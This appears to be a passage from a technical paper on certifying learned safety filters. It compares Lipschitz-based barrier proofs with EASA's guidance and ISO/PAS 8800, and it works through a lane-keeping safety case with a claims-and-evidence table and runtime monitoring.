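EASA wants evidence that the trained model is stable over the whole ODD, meaning that small disturbances such as sensor noise do not change its output too much. A Lipschitz constant bounds this change directly. If L_h is 3 and noise moves the estimated state by at most 0.02, h changes by at most 0.06 at every state where the constant is valid. EASA also accepts test cases if they include ordinary conditions, edges and corners, but these can miss a dip in h between the tested states.

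EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness in adverse conditions but describes them as limited to local evaluations. That was fair for networks that process images, but it is now too pessimistic for small safety functions, because verifiers like that of Vertovec and colleagues certify whole regions of states when the equations are known.

However, a Lipschitz proof does not fit every part of EASA's process. For learned components, EASA wants performance measures that yield an empirical probability for each type of failure, such as a violation probability. A Lipschitz proof gives no such probability, because it fails only when a premise is false, and nobody can say how often that happens. Aviation regulators have long assigned no failure rate to ordinary software, relying instead on a disciplined development process to remove errors. Evidence for each premise of a Lipschitz proof would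 fit best into the part of the safety case that covers development.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of car makers

For cars, the closest counterpart is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800. It describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue for "the absence of unreasonable risk". This aim is weaker than safety at every state, because it allows a few bad states if the risk they cause is low enough. A violation probability suits this aim well if the manufacturer can also say how often cars reach the bad states and how much harm follows.

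The specification covers machine learning in general, not the details of any one method. ISO's draft has separate sections on the categories of evidence and on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments. A manufacturer could therefore present a covering radius as one piece of evidence among several.

A summary of *ISO/PAS 8800* on a software project's website lists requirements for training, validation and test data, coverage metrics, and a formal specification of the operational design domain (ODD) among the main topics. Coverage by category is a much weaker condition than an ε-net. Three kinds of weather, two of light and four of bend give 24 combinations, and a data set can contain a hundred recordings of each with the car in the middle of the lane every time.

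ISO also provides for refining the definition of the input space. In its worked example, BSI, the British standards body, refines this definition and the safety requirements together in an iterative process. A mathematical reason to do so is that a stricter requirement on h leaves less margin, which shrinks the permitted covering radius, so the existing data may support only a smaller domain.

### A safety argument for a lane-keeping filter

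Suppose an engineer wants to argue that a learned filter keeps a car in its lane. The engineer scales the four state variables so that the region to check is a cube of side 1. After the deduction for model error, the barrier condition holds with a margin of 0.05 at every grid point, and its value changes by at most 2 per unit of distance. The model error bound covers bends, side wind and load, so nothing else varies with time.

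The margin then allows a total distance of 0.05/2 = 0.025. Sensor error uses 0.005 of this, and movement between updates uses another 0.01 if the state moves at most 1 unit per second and the computer updates the steering every 0.01 seconds. That leaves a covering radius of 0.01, which requires a grid of 100 million points, few enough for a computer to check. Updating the steering twice as often raises the permitted radius to 0.015 and cuts the grid to about 20 million points.

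| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Sign of failure in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car is inside its ODD | Range checks on speed, bends and weather | The list omits nothing that affects steering | Unexplained errors inside the listed ranges |
| The car starts in C | h at the estimated state is at least L_h times the sensor error | The sensor error bound holds | Two sensors disagree by more than their bounds allow |
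| C lies inside the lane | h is negative, with a margin, on a net around the region | L_h is valid | The car crosses the line while h is positive |
| Some allowed steering angle always works | The grid check | The slope limit of 2 is valid | The filter finds no solution |
| The model is accurate enough | Physical limits on load, wind and tyres | The car never meets ice or worse tyres | Measured motion differs from the prediction by more than the bound |
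| The steering updates in time | Timing tests on the car's computer | The tests included the slowest case | A timer records a late update |
| Fewer than 0.1% of journeys contain a violation, with 99% confidence | 4,606 independent test journeys without one | Test journeys resemble those in use | Violations are more frequent than 0.1% |

The last claim does not depend on the others, so it offers some protection if a premise of the proof is false. Three violations in the first 100 journeys would already be evidence against it, because the chance of three or more is below 0.02% if the true rate is 0.1%.

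The slope limit is harder to monitor, because the filter may keep finding solutions for years at states where the limit happens to hold. The car's computer can test the limit more directly by evaluating the condition at each state the car visits, using the steering angle stored for the nearest grid point. If the value has dropped by more than twice the distance to that point, the limit of 2 is wrong, though no number of smaller drops can confirm it.

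EASA asks for most of this monitoring. A system should detect when its inputs leave the ODD's range or distribution, and when its outputs or confidence fall outside specified limits. It should also record the results.

EASA also requires a way to stay safe after a monitor raises an alarm, and the filter's h provides a useful alarm. If h at the estimated state is below −L_h times the sensor error, the true state has left C. The proof shows that this can't happen to a car that started in C if the assumptions in the table hold, so at least one of them must be false. The time left to respond depends on the distance between C and the edge of the region. A buffer 0.1 wide gives the car at least 0.1 seconds, which is enough for an automatic backup but not for a driver, and leaves at most 41% of the cube's volume for C. A buffer wide enough to give half a second would leave no volume for C.
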